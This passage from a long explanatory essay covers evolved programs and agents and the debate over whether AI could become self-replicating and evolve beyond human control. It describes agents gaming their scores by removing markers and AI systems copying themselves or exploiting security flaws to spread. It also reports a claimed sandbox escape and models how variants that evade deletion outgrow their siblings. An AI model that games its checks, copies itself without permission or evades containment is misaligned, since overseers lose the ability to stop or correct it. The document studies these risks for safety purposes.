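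Running-time analysis estimates how many candidates a search must try. Suppose a design has *n* switches, all in the wrong position, and each mutation flips one at random. The search keeps a change unless it lowers the number of correct switches. When *k* switches are still wrong, the chance of an improvement is *k*/*n*, so the average wait is *n*/*k* trials. The average total is *n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), or about 519 trials for 100 switches. This formula predicts the number of trials well, but only because each switch affects the score independently of the others.

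Proofs for genetic programming also tend to use simplified problems. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses artificial problems in which the search prefers the smaller of two programs with equal scores. This rule prevents bloat, but it also rejects an added piece that doesn't yet raise the score. If several pieces help only in combination, a search that adds them one at a time may never collect them. A simple crossover that joins whole programs makes this failure less likely.

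For more realistic tasks, engineers can look at how often runs have succeeded on similar problems. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) reviewed 54 papers that used a set of 29 beginners' programming problems. Evolutionary methods had solved all but three at least once, but the share of successful runs varied with the problem and the method. Results were worse when a problem had several subproblems or required loops.

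### Will a good score hold on new tests?

The highest score in a large group is usually due partly to luck. Suppose that 80 agents can each solve 40 per cent of a large collection of tasks, and that each attempts 60 tasks drawn at random. An agent solves 24 on average, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.8. Each agent has a 1.3 per cent chance of solving 33 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 80 does so is about two in three. The highest of the 80 scores averages about 33 tasks, or 55 per cent, although the agent that achieves it can solve only 40 per cent of the collection.

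With *p* as the true success rate and *n* as the number of tasks per agent, the expected best score is approximately

*p* + *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *c* depends on how many agents the engineer compares. It is about 1.5 for 10 agents, 2.4 for 80 and 3.2 for 1,000. If every agent's true rate is 40 per cent, the expected best scores are:

| Agents compared | 60 tasks each | 600 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
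| 10 | 50% | 43% |
| 80 | 55% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 47% |

To correct this, the engineer can retest the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 40 per cent. A retest on 60 tasks is still noisy and could easily give 34 or 46 per cent, but it isn't biased in the agent's favour. This holds only if the engineer doesn't use the retest to choose again. Retesting ten of these agents on 60 fresh tasks each and reporting the highest score would give about 50 per cent.

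Agents in a real search do differ in ability, so a winner's lead usually reflects both ability and luck. If true success rates averaged 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, agents that scored 55 per cent on 60 tasks would have an average true rate of about 46 per cent.

Luck probably explains part of the drop in score when the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent was tested on the full benchmark, but not the system's rise from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20 per cent and attempted 60 tasks, the best would score only about 33 per cent.

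The calculation assumes that the agents' results are independent. In practice, related agents attempting the same tasks tend to succeed and fail together, so one is less likely to stand out by luck. But many generations of selection on the same tasks can also inflate the score by producing agents suited to those tasks in particular. Testing the agents on new tasks reveals whether luck or repeated selection has inflated their scores.

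Ferguson and Lalejini counted a program as a solution only if it passed all 100 training cases and 1,000 cases not used in selection. Even under this demanding check, a program that fails on 0.3 per cent of such cases would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. Testing on new cases from the same source also can't show how a program will handle cases of a different kind.

### Will the agent behave well in new conditions?

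An ant running IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, RIGHT) ate all the food on the small trail where the program evolved, which had a corner but no gaps. On a straight trail with a gap, the same program gets stuck. The ant starts at (0,0) facing east, with food at (1,0), (2,0), (4,0) and (5,0) and a gap at (3,0). It eats the first two pieces, finds the next square empty, and turns right. The squares to the south and north are also empty, and it has already eaten the food to the west. After four turns it faces east again, and it keeps spinning until its time runs out.

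The ant's less successful parent, IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, MOVE), would walk across the gap and eat all four pieces in five actions. On the trail with a corner, it scored half as much as its child. Neither program is better in general, and the choice of trail decided which one selection favoured.

Koza's perfect ant copes with more because it looks to both sides before stepping forward, but it would also fail on some trails. Suppose a trail runs east, turns south at (3,0), and has no food at (3,0) or (3,1), so the next piece is at (3,2) and the rest lies further south. The ant steps to (3,0), finds nothing ahead or on either side, and carries on east. From then on it looks only at its own row and the rows next to it, so it never finds the trail again. Scoring ants on many trails would favour more general programs, but only for the kinds of gap and corner those trails contain.

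### The reality gap

Engineers usually evolve robot controllers in simulation, which is faster and cheaper than using real robots. The controllers often perform worse on a physical robot, and roboticists call this difference the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it with a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. Over ten runs, the best gaits evolved in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in the simulator, but 411 millimetres on the real robot, with a standard deviation of 425.

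Because so few numbers defined each gait, Mouret and colleagues could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. Many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, but selection in simulation often favoured gaits that depended on the simulator's errors, especially in how feet slip on the ground. An engineer who knows where a simulator is unreliable can avoid such designs, but the search uses only the score.

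Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Evolving on the real robot.** This avoids the simulator, but it is slow, even for a task as simple as Floreano and Mondada's, and it wears out the hardware. As *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) points out, a gap remains unless the robot evolves in the environment where it will work. Thompson's circuit evolved on a real chip and still malfunctioned at other temperatures.
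- **Adding noise to the simulation.** Random errors make it harder for a controller to rely on exact details. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) describes an early finding that too much noise was better than too little. Nick Jakobi and colleagues later found that too much could also prevent controllers from transferring. Mouret and colleagues add that there is no general method for choosing what to make noisy.
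- **Using measurements from the robot.** *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes a proposal to build recorded sensor readings into the simulator, add a modest amount of noise, and finish evolution on the real hardware.
- **Predicting which behaviours will transfer.** Mouret and colleagues gave each gait a second score, which estimated how closely the simulation would match reality. Every 20 generations, the robot tried the most unusual gait in the population, and the program used the result to improve its estimates.

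The last method needed only about ten tests on the robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that its gaits covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. These gaits did better on the robot than those from alternatives Mouret and colleagues tried, such as evolving directly on the robot with 20 tests, or evolving in simulation and adjusting the gait afterwards. The best possible gaits covered about 1.5 metres, so the method gave up some speed for a more reliable prediction. But a gait with two settings is a very easy case, and a more complex controller would have far more ways to exploit a simulator.

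Software agents can face a similar gap when their opponents change. Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against one human-written opponent at a time. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or draw with 96.3 per cent of the 294 human warriors, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9 per cent on average. When each new warrior also had to beat its predecessors, the average rose over successive rounds, even though the search never used the human warriors from the final test. One warrior that Kumar and colleagues chose as an example beat 80 per cent of them. Training against varied opponents therefore helped, and training on varied trails might help an ant in the same way. Coding agents that edit their own harnesses have also had mixed success in new settings.

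### Can anyone prove a property for all inputs?

A proof can cover all of a program's inputs, including those that tests miss. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on how far people can automate such proofs. His theorem applies to any property that concerns what a program does, rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

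Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever opens a certain valve. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in a simulation, where P can't reach the valve, and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if P finishes. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether P finishes or runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

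The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that IF-FOOD-AHEAD(MOVE, RIGHT) never steps onto an empty square, and that it will spin forever once there is no food on any side. A checker that sometimes answers "unknown" can still be useful, and engineers can restrict the search to programs that are easy to check.

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs may use unlimited memory. A controller with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, so a computer could in principle examine them all. This is practical for small programs, but 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

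### Turning counterexamples into tests

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a candidate meets a specification for all inputs. When a candidate fails, many verifiers can supply a counterexample, an input on which it goes wrong. The search can then add this input to its tests and look for a candidate that passes them all. *Approaches for Synthesis Conjectures in an SMT Solver* (2014) gives an example in which a solver looked for a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

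| Candidate | Counterexample (*x*, *y*) | Candidate's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| *y* | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| *x* + *y* | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 if *x* ≤ 1, otherwise *x* | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| *y* if *x* ≤ *y*, otherwise *x* | None | | |

Each candidate passes all the tests found before it. Five tests were enough to reach a correct program, and the verifier then proved that it works for every pair of whole numbers.

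The solver in this example did not use evolution, but in 2017 Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan combined the same loop with genetic programming, in a method they called counterexample-driven genetic programming. The counterexamples serve as test cases, and a program scores better the more of them it passes. On a set of standard problems, the method typically found provably correct programs faster and with fewer tests than the alternatives they compared it with.

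Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, took fitness directly from a model checker, a verifier that examines all the ways a program can run. Their programs had to stop two processes from using a shared resource at the same time and ensure that each process eventually got its turn. A pass or fail result would have given the search little guidance, so the checker graded each requirement on four levels, from "no run satisfies it" to "every run satisfies it". Programs got no credit for giving the processes their turns if they could let both use the resource at once.

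Each search started with 150 random programs and used only mutation, for up to 2,000 iterations. One successful run first produced a program that kept the processes apart but could leave one waiting forever. A mutation then added a line that slightly lowered the program's score, because the scoring included a small penalty for length. A later mutation made the line useful, and the result resembled a well-known solution, Dekker's algorithm. Katz and Peled also ran searches that started from existing solutions and had extra building blocks. These produced two programs that are arguably simpler than another classic solution, Peterson's algorithm.

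The proofs for these programs cover two processes. Many useful programs must work for any number of processes, or for lists of any length, and no algorithm can decide whether every such program is correct. Katz and Peled accept a program of this kind once it has passed exhaustive checks at many particular sizes, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

A proof also covers only what the specification requires. GenProg's "repaired" sorting program, which always returned an empty list, would pass a verifier that checked only whether the output was in order. For a robot, the specification must also include a model of the physical world, so the reality gap can reappear as an error in the model that a valid proof assumes.

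### Faults that do not reach the output

Without a proof, engineers depend on tests, which can miss faults deep inside a large program. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) evolved ten very large trees to calculate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Most of the trees had tens of thousands of nodes, and several made errors. Langdon then changed the value each node produced, one node at a time, on each of the 20 test cases. Of 9,743,720 such changes, 99.7 per cent left the output the same.

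Changes disappear because many operations discard information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, for example, and multiplying by zero removes any difference. In the Fibonacci trees, a change was about 100 times less likely to survive after passing through 14 to 23 levels. Replacing a value with a random number had almost the same effect as adding 1 to it.

Deep trees are therefore less fragile than a programmer might expect. Most deep mutations don't change the output, which also helps explain why progress slows as trees grow. A mutation that had no effect on these 20 inputs might still change the output on another. A tester who checks only the final output will miss most deep faults. Langdon estimates that a check should be within about five to seven levels of a fault to catch it reliably.

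Human-written software also often tolerates random mutations, as Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) found in *Software mutational robustness*. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon (2024) altered an image-processing program written in C and found that almost no changes more than 30 nested functions deep affected its output, apart from those that triggered the program's own error checks.

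Other programs are far more sensitive. In Core War, a small edit can completely change the result of a battle. Even so, Kumar and colleagues used a warrior's source code alone to partly predict how it would do against human-designed opponents. Their statistical model accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in performance between warriors, which might be enough to screen candidates before testing but not to replace the tests.

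### What is peculiar to evolution

Rice's theorem applies to every program, whether a person wrote it or a search found it. Mouret and colleagues note that the reality gap also affects other optimisation methods. The selection effect appears whenever someone picks the best of many noisy results, so a researcher who trains 80 networks with gradients and publishes the best score has the same problem. Evolution can make the effect larger, because a run may compare thousands of candidates.

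Of the four senses, dependence on the history of a run comes closest to being specific to evolution. A single mutation with no visible benefit can decide where a lineage ends up. But gradient-trained networks also turn out differently when they start from different random weights, and the replay experiments did not compare the two methods. The experiments give good reason to expect different evolutionary runs to produce different mechanisms, but they do not show that evolved agents are less predictable than trained ones.

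An engineer who can't predict an evolved design may still be able to predict how it is likely to fail. Nobody could have named the exact gait that would exploit the robot simulator, but anyone familiar with earlier work could have expected some gait to do so. This distinction matters when a court asks whether a harm was foreseeable.

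## Who controls reproduction and selection

A dog breeder can't know exactly how a puppy will turn out, but can decide whether it will have puppies of its own. Engineers who breed agents may likewise be able to control a process whose results they can't predict. They have five levers:

- **Variation.** Which parts of a candidate may change, and how?
- **Scoring.** What does the fitness function measure?
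- **Reproduction.** Which candidates become parents, and how many copies do they leave?
- **Location.** Which computers, networks and data can a candidate reach while it runs?
- **Stopping.** Can someone halt a line of descent, delete its members or go back to an earlier version?

An engineer can lose one means of control over an agent and keep the others. When one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents removed the markers that its score depended on, the scoring failed, but the agent was still confined to the researchers' computers and they could still delete it. Some means of control depend on others, though. Nobody can delete a lineage without knowing where its copies are, so if an agent could copy itself to unknown computers, engineers would lose both control over where it runs and the ability to stop it.

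### Safeguards around self-rewriting agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from altering the computer it runs on. Agents had limited network access and a strict time limit, and they could rewrite only their own code. The archive also served as a safeguard because it recorded the origin of each change and let the researchers return to any earlier version. The researchers monitored the agents' scores and code changes, found no malicious behaviour, and did not use the evolved agents on real projects.

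The hyperagents ran in similar containers, with no general internet access. Zhang and colleagues published logs of the prompts, tool calls and code changes so that others could audit them. They also kept the final test tasks away from the agents. They acknowledge that this stops agents from learning the test answers but not from gaming the practice scores.

These safeguards confined the agents, but nobody approved individual changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored each child and archived it automatically. A run that makes 80 agents in two weeks produces about six a day, few enough for a person to read every change, but a faster system could produce far more than anyone could read. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems may evolve faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may become infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

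Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change how parents were selected in either project. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, the reason was limited computing power, which will matter less as computing gets cheaper. With hyperagents, they wanted to keep the experiment safe, prevent gaming and make the runs comparable. Their ideas for future work include letting a system modify its evaluation, its execution environment and eventually its hardware, which would give it most of the control over its own evolution. But they also suggest building in a part that agents can't modify and that can halt the rest.

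### When agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues did hand over the reproduction lever. The runs began with a rule that picked parents at random, and agents could rewrite the rule. At each step, the code of the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents. These are the average scores on paper reviewing and robot rewards, starting from 0.030:

| How the system chose parents | Final score |
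|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 |
| By a rule that agents could rewrite | 0.491 |
| By the researchers' formula | 0.532 |

With five runs of each method, none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that performance suffers when researchers keep this control.

In every run, the agents soon wrote a rule of a kind that statisticians already knew. It adds a bonus to each agent's score,

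*c* × √(ln(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)),

where *N* is the total number of children so far, *n* is the number the agent itself has had, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that *N* is 50 and *c* is 0.2. An agent that scores 0.6 and has nine children gets a total of about 0.73. One that scores 0.4 and has no children gets about 0.80, so the rule picks the less successful but untried agent.

The set-up had a loophole because the agent that chose the parents was also a candidate. If an agent's rule had always picked the newest agent in the archive, it would have picked itself. Its child would then have become the newest agent and inherited the rule, so this lineage would have done all the reproducing, whatever its score. The rules that Zhang and colleagues describe all took scores into account. But once candidates influence who reproduces, a trait can spread because it helps agents get chosen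 as parents, even if the fitness function doesn't reward it.

### Creativity against control

*Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI*, a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, describes a general tension between control and creativity behind such choices. An open-ended search is meant to keep producing new things instead of stopping at a target, and researchers value it because it can find designs that nobody thought to ask for. Constraints strict enough to exclude every unwelcome surprise would probably exclude many welcome ones too. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether people can control the creativity of such systems productively and predictably.

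How much creativity an engineer gives up depends on which control they use. Limiting variation can mean giving up a lot. For example, Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent made little or no progress on paper decisions. A sandbox sacrifices much less because it restricts what an agent can affect, not how it is designed. That holds only during development. An agent that books travel or repairs a company's software has to reach the outside world to be useful, so its owner has a strong reason to loosen the sandbox.

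### Tierra, where survival was the score

In the systems described so far, a person chose what counted as success. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which nobody made that choice. Its memory held up to 60,000 instructions, and Ray placed in it a single handwritten program of 80 instructions. The program measured its own length, reserved space for its offspring, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and set the copy running.

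The computer gave each program a slice of processor time in turn. When memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest. Random errors altered the programs' code. The system set no task and gave no scores, so the programs that left the most copies became common.

A program could change only its own memory and the space reserved for its offspring, but it could read and run code anywhere. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost their copying section and found and ran a neighbour's instead. They had little more than half as many instructions to copy as their hosts, so they could multiply faster. But they could not reproduce without hosts, so their numbers fell when they became too common.

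The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that hosts then evolved resistance, and that hyperparasites appeared, which exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's code, the hyperparasite took over the parasite's processor time to copy itself. Programs that could reproduce only in groups appeared later, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

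adaptivesoftware points out in *The artificial life lesson* that these parasites differ from the falling creatures in Karl Sims's experiments. Sims's creatures exploited a badly written score, which he could correct. Ray had written no score, so he could correct only the rules of the environment.

Ray still had considerable influence. He wrote the ancestor, set the error rate and decided how to divide processor time among programs. When every program got an equal slice, short programs had an advantage, which he could remove by giving longer programs more time. Tierra's programs also could not run outside the simulated computer, because real processors do not use its instructions.

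Biologists make a similar distinction between artificial and natural selection experiments. According to *Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality*, a study of guppies, the experimenter in an artificial selection experiment controls which individuals breed. In a natural selection experiment, the experimenter controls a condition and the environment determines which individuals breed, even in a laboratory. Tierra was a natural selection experiment in a contained environment.

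### Avida's mixture of rewards and survival

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing Avida in 1993. Both the digital organisms that played dead in Ofria's experiment and those that evolved the EQU function ran in Avida. Its organisms copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but each has its own protected memory. Experimenters can give extra processor time to organisms that perform chosen logic functions. They then control only part of what determines fitness, since any other trait that helps an organism copy itself also spreads.

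The protected memory prevents Tierra's kind of parasitism, so the rules of an environment strongly affect which kinds of cheating can evolve. Luis Zaman and colleagues later deliberately added parasites, which could infect a host that performed at least one of the same logic functions and take part of its processor time. Hosts could escape by changing which functions they performed, and the parasites then evolved to perform the new functions too. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites reached more complex functions than hosts without them.

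The table compares these systems with a hypothetical agent that copies itself across the internet.

| System | What determines success? | Who or what chooses parents? | Where do candidates run? | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers' benchmark | Researchers' formula | Sandbox | Yes |
| Hyperagents that can edit parent selection | Researchers' tasks | Newest agent | Sandbox | Yes |
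| Avida | Researchers' rewards and survival | Nobody; organisms copy themselves | Simulated computer | Yes |
| Tierra | Survival | Nobody; programs copy themselves | Simulated computer | Yes |
| Self-copying agent on the internet | Survival | Nobody; agents copy themselves | Other people's computers | Only if they can find the copies |

### The case that AI is becoming evolvable

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher argued in the journal PNAS that AI could move towards the bottom of this table. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which success in an open environment determines what spreads. Their argument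 has roughly six premises:

1. Evolution needs only things that multiply, pass on their traits, and vary in ways that affect how many copies they leave. It does not need genes or cells.
2. AI systems increasingly meet these conditions. Developers copy models, alter them, merge them and keep the versions that do well.
3. AI can evolve faster than organisms, because it can pass on acquired traits and does not have to wait for lucky mutations.
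4. In an ecosystem scenario, selection tends to produce selfish replicators that cheat, deceive and exploit others, as in Tierra.
5. Breeding may not stay under control, because people select AI for cognitive ability, which also helps a system evade control.
6. A replicator can do great harm without being intelligent or malicious.

From these premises they conclude that people must keep control of AI reproduction.

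The third premise refers to a real difference from biology. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles their parent built up at work. But if an agent saves a useful discovery in its notes or its weights, every copy has it from the start. Hyperagents already pass their notes on earlier results to later generations. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), Rob Brooks describes another possibility that Müller and colleagues raise. Bacteria can acquire resistance to an antibiotic by taking up genes from another lineage, and a language model might similarly work out which function it lacks and find code for it online.

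For the fifth premise, Müller and colleagues compare AI with livestock and crops. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs. These traits do not help the organism escape from the farm, but greater cognitive ability might.

The sixth premise relies on cases such as the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria poisoned much of the life around them merely by releasing oxygen. *Robot Evolution* (2021) had already argued that evolving physical robots could do serious harm with no more than an animal's intelligence, especially if they worked together.

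According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues accept that experiments in open-ended self-improvement remain in sandboxes, that known agents could not fully replicate themselves, and that people still maintain the systems. They consider catastrophe less likely in a breeder scenario. They suggest that AI may be starting a "major transition", a change in evolution as deep as the origin of multicellular life, but do not treat this as settled. Brooks is more sceptical, pointing out that growing complexity and new kinds of cooperation also occur in ordinary evolution.

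Under their proposals, developers would need human approval before a system could deploy or host itself, and would record where each modification to a model came from. Routine tests would make deception disadvantageous. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, central human control of reproduction has to be "absolute and complete".

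Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection can act on AI that has not escaped. In his account, companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI may outcompete more cautious rivals, and the AI systems that benefit may be those that deceive and acquire power. His remedies include designing the motives of AI systems carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation. Müller and colleagues put more weight on who controls reproduction and do not claim that AI is already evolving in the wild.

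### Must control be perfect?

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for whatever evades it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The direction of selection is clear, but variants that can evade control still have to appear and survive.

Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent are loose on a network. Each makes five more copies, and defenders delete 90 per cent of them before they can copy themselves. Each agent then leaves 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successors on average, so after ten generations only about one agent remains. Suppose there is also one variant that is harder to detect, so defenders delete only 70 per cent of its copies. It leaves 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 successors on average and has about 58 descendants after ten generations. The defenders have nearly eliminated the original agent, but the remaining population is harder to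 remove.

If defenders could delete 85 per cent of the variant's copies, however, it would leave only 0.75 successors on average and also die out. Control can be imperfect as long as it keeps every variant below an average of one successor. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, by finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, though it helped that the virus had no animal host and evolved slowly.

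The third premise matters here because a shrinking population has little time to produce an evasive variant. The original 1,000 agents and their successors would make about 10,000 copies before dying out. If one copy in a million were evasive, the chance of any appearing would be about 1 per cent. If a language model could redesign itself so well that one copy in a thousand was evasive, about ten would appear. By these estimates, control need not be "absolute and complete", but the margin for error could be small.

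### Domesticated AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, and Boudry returns to their argument in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They argue that the more foresight and intelligent direction an evolutionary process involves, the less it resembles Darwinian evolution in the wild. They see AI development as domestication, because developers choose which systems to continue and can choose obedient, unaggressive ones even in a ruthless market. They agree that AI which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

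Boudry extended this reply to Müller and colleagues in a letter to PNAS. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, examines Müller and colleagues' examples. Boudry argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeding programme, not a step towards evolution in the wild, because people set the benchmarks that determine which of its agents reproduce. He is right about scoring and reproduction, although the agents have more freedom over variation than earlier candidates had.

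Müller and colleagues had already objected that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Even if its maker selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries for offensive capability. Boudry replies that thousands of separate owners also bred dogs and medieval crops, and that their different tastes produced varied breeds. On this view, a criminal who breeds a harmful AI is still a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's intentions.

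The two views can be hard to separate, as an episode from 2025 shows. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. The qualities that pleased users had prolonged the model's use. For Boudry, this would be like breeding poodles for their fluffiness. Müller and colleagues ask who is controlling whom in such cases, and give the example of people breeding cannabis for a stronger drug. On either view, OpenAI could have refused to bring the model back, so it still controlled whether the model remained available.

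Boudry also challenges the link between ability and escape. Engineers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control, which refutes the idea that any increase in ability makes a system uncontrollable. But a chess program's moves don't affect how many copies of it exist. A coding agent can find weaknesses in software and move files between computers, so its abilities are more closely connected to reproduction.

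The contrast between domestication and blind selection is also less sharp than Boudry's argument suggests. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* explains that Darwin separated methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a result, from unconscious selection, in which traits accumulate without anyone intending them. Darwin thought that natural selection would inevitably continue in environments made by people. For example, generations of rice farmers pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognise, and one form of it evolved to look like young rice. The farmers' own weeding selected for a weed that was harder to spot, which was the opposite of what they wanted. Ofria's organisms that played dead evolved in much the same way.

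### The answer from Müller and colleagues

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeding can go wrong even if people stay in charge. As AI systems grow more complex, breeders won't understand how they work inside, so they will have to judge them by their behaviour, but behavioural tests can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures.

Testing a system's behaviour can miss rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system handling a billion tasks a day would fail 300,000 times a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging by behaviour carries risk, but replies that dog breeders also worked this way for thousands of years. However, dogs have long generations and cannot multiply into millions of copies overnight, so breeders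 usually had time to correct a mistake. AI systems trained with gradients have the same testing problem, so it is not an objection to evolution in particular.

Müller and colleagues also argue that the ecosystem scenario has come closer. They cite Xudong Pan and colleagues (2025), who gave 32 AI systems the means to copy themselves and found that 11 could do it without human help. They also cite a 2026 paper in which language models copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security weaknesses. This is a change from April, when they wrote that known agents could not fully replicate. The two statements are compatible if full replication means that a system can also obtain computing power and keep itself running indefinitely.

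Copying is only one part of evolution. A commenter on Boudry's essay mentions an incident in which an agent driven by OpenAI models reportedly broke out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That would be a failure of the location lever, but evolution would also require the agent to leave copies that differ in ways that affect how many surviving copies each one leaves. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying in their examples did not result from evolution, but think it makes the transition to evolution possible.

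They also invoke the precautionary principle, that people should not wait for certainty before preventing serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. In his account, opposition to nuclear energy led to more deaths from air pollution, and opposition to a vitamin-enriched rice led to more blindness. The disagreement matters less for the riskiest case, the release of self-replicating agents, because Boudry supports banning it.

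He nevertheless expects that some AI will eventually get loose, leading to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He argues that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and that obedient AI could help hunt down feral AI. But a fungus that infects many amphibian species has helped drive dozens of them to extinction, partly because it can persist in one species while wiping out another. The record of computer viruses is more reassuring, but most of them cannot redesign themselves when defenders find a countermeasure.

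### The premise that divides them

Both sides accept that selection in an open environment can produce selfish replicators, and that people should prevent it. They disagree mainly about the fifth premise, which concerns whether people's choices will still determine which AI systems multiply as the systems become more capable.

Price's equation, which separates the effect of selection from that of transmission, helps here. Let *z* be a system's tendency to resist control. Divide its relative fitness into *w*ₚ, which comes from copies that people chose to make, and *w*ₛ, which comes from copies that the system made without permission. If copies inherit *z* unchanged, the change in its average is

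Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*ₚ, *z*) + Cov(*w*ₛ, *z*).

If Boudry is right, the first term is negative because developers reject systems that resist them, and the second is close to zero because systems seldom copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues expect the first term to become positive if resistance accompanies the abilities people want, and the second to grow as systems get better at copying themselves.

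There is little evidence so far on the first term. Shao and colleagues' search for better coding workflows unintentionally removed most of an agent's refusals of harmful requests. But an agent that refuses less often is more obedient, so the result fits Boudry's view that people select for usefulness. It also shows that a useful agent is not necessarily safe.

An experiment could measure the first term more directly. Researchers could breed agents in a sandbox for ability alone, then give ancestors and descendants staged opportunities to prevent a shutdown or copy themselves without permission. A second set of lineages, with parents chosen at random, would separate the effects of editing from those of selection. A rise in resistance along with ability only in the selected lineages would be strong evidence for Müller and colleagues' view, while Boudry's position would be stronger if resistance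 stayed level through large gains in ability. The tests would have to be hard to recognise, or the experiment might select for agents that hide their resistance when tested.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether deployed systems make new instances of themselves, pass changes on to later instances, generate variation, face selection pressure, and have access to outside resources. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges. They would also prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision.

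Such records could reveal whether a trait that no developer had selected was spreading. They would not cover a lineage that had already escaped, or one whose owner kept no records. In those cases, investigators would have to find the copies and check whether the more evasive ones were leaving more descendants.

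## Whether an evolved agent can have goals of its own

A lineage of programs can become harder to control even if none of its members wants anything. Tierra's parasites, for example, are only 45 instructions long, and nobody would say they want to survive. A technical subject, by contrast, would act for goals of its own. Evolution can seem like a natural way to produce one, because if nobody gives an evolved agent its goals, they seem to be the agent's own.

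Discussions of this idea often depend on what "autonomous" means, and the word has at least four meanings. An autonomous agent may act without supervision, rewrite its own program, maintain its own existence, or act for its own goals. Three agents make good test cases: Koza's ant, which followed a food trail; Floreano and Mondada's wheeled robot, which drove laps of a corridor; and a coding agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own harness.

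### Acting without supervision

In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how researchers use the word in artificial life, a field that studies life by building imitations of it, and found no agreed definition. Many engineers call a robot autonomous if it works without continuous human intervention, and one author even applied the word to remotely controlled explorers on Mars.

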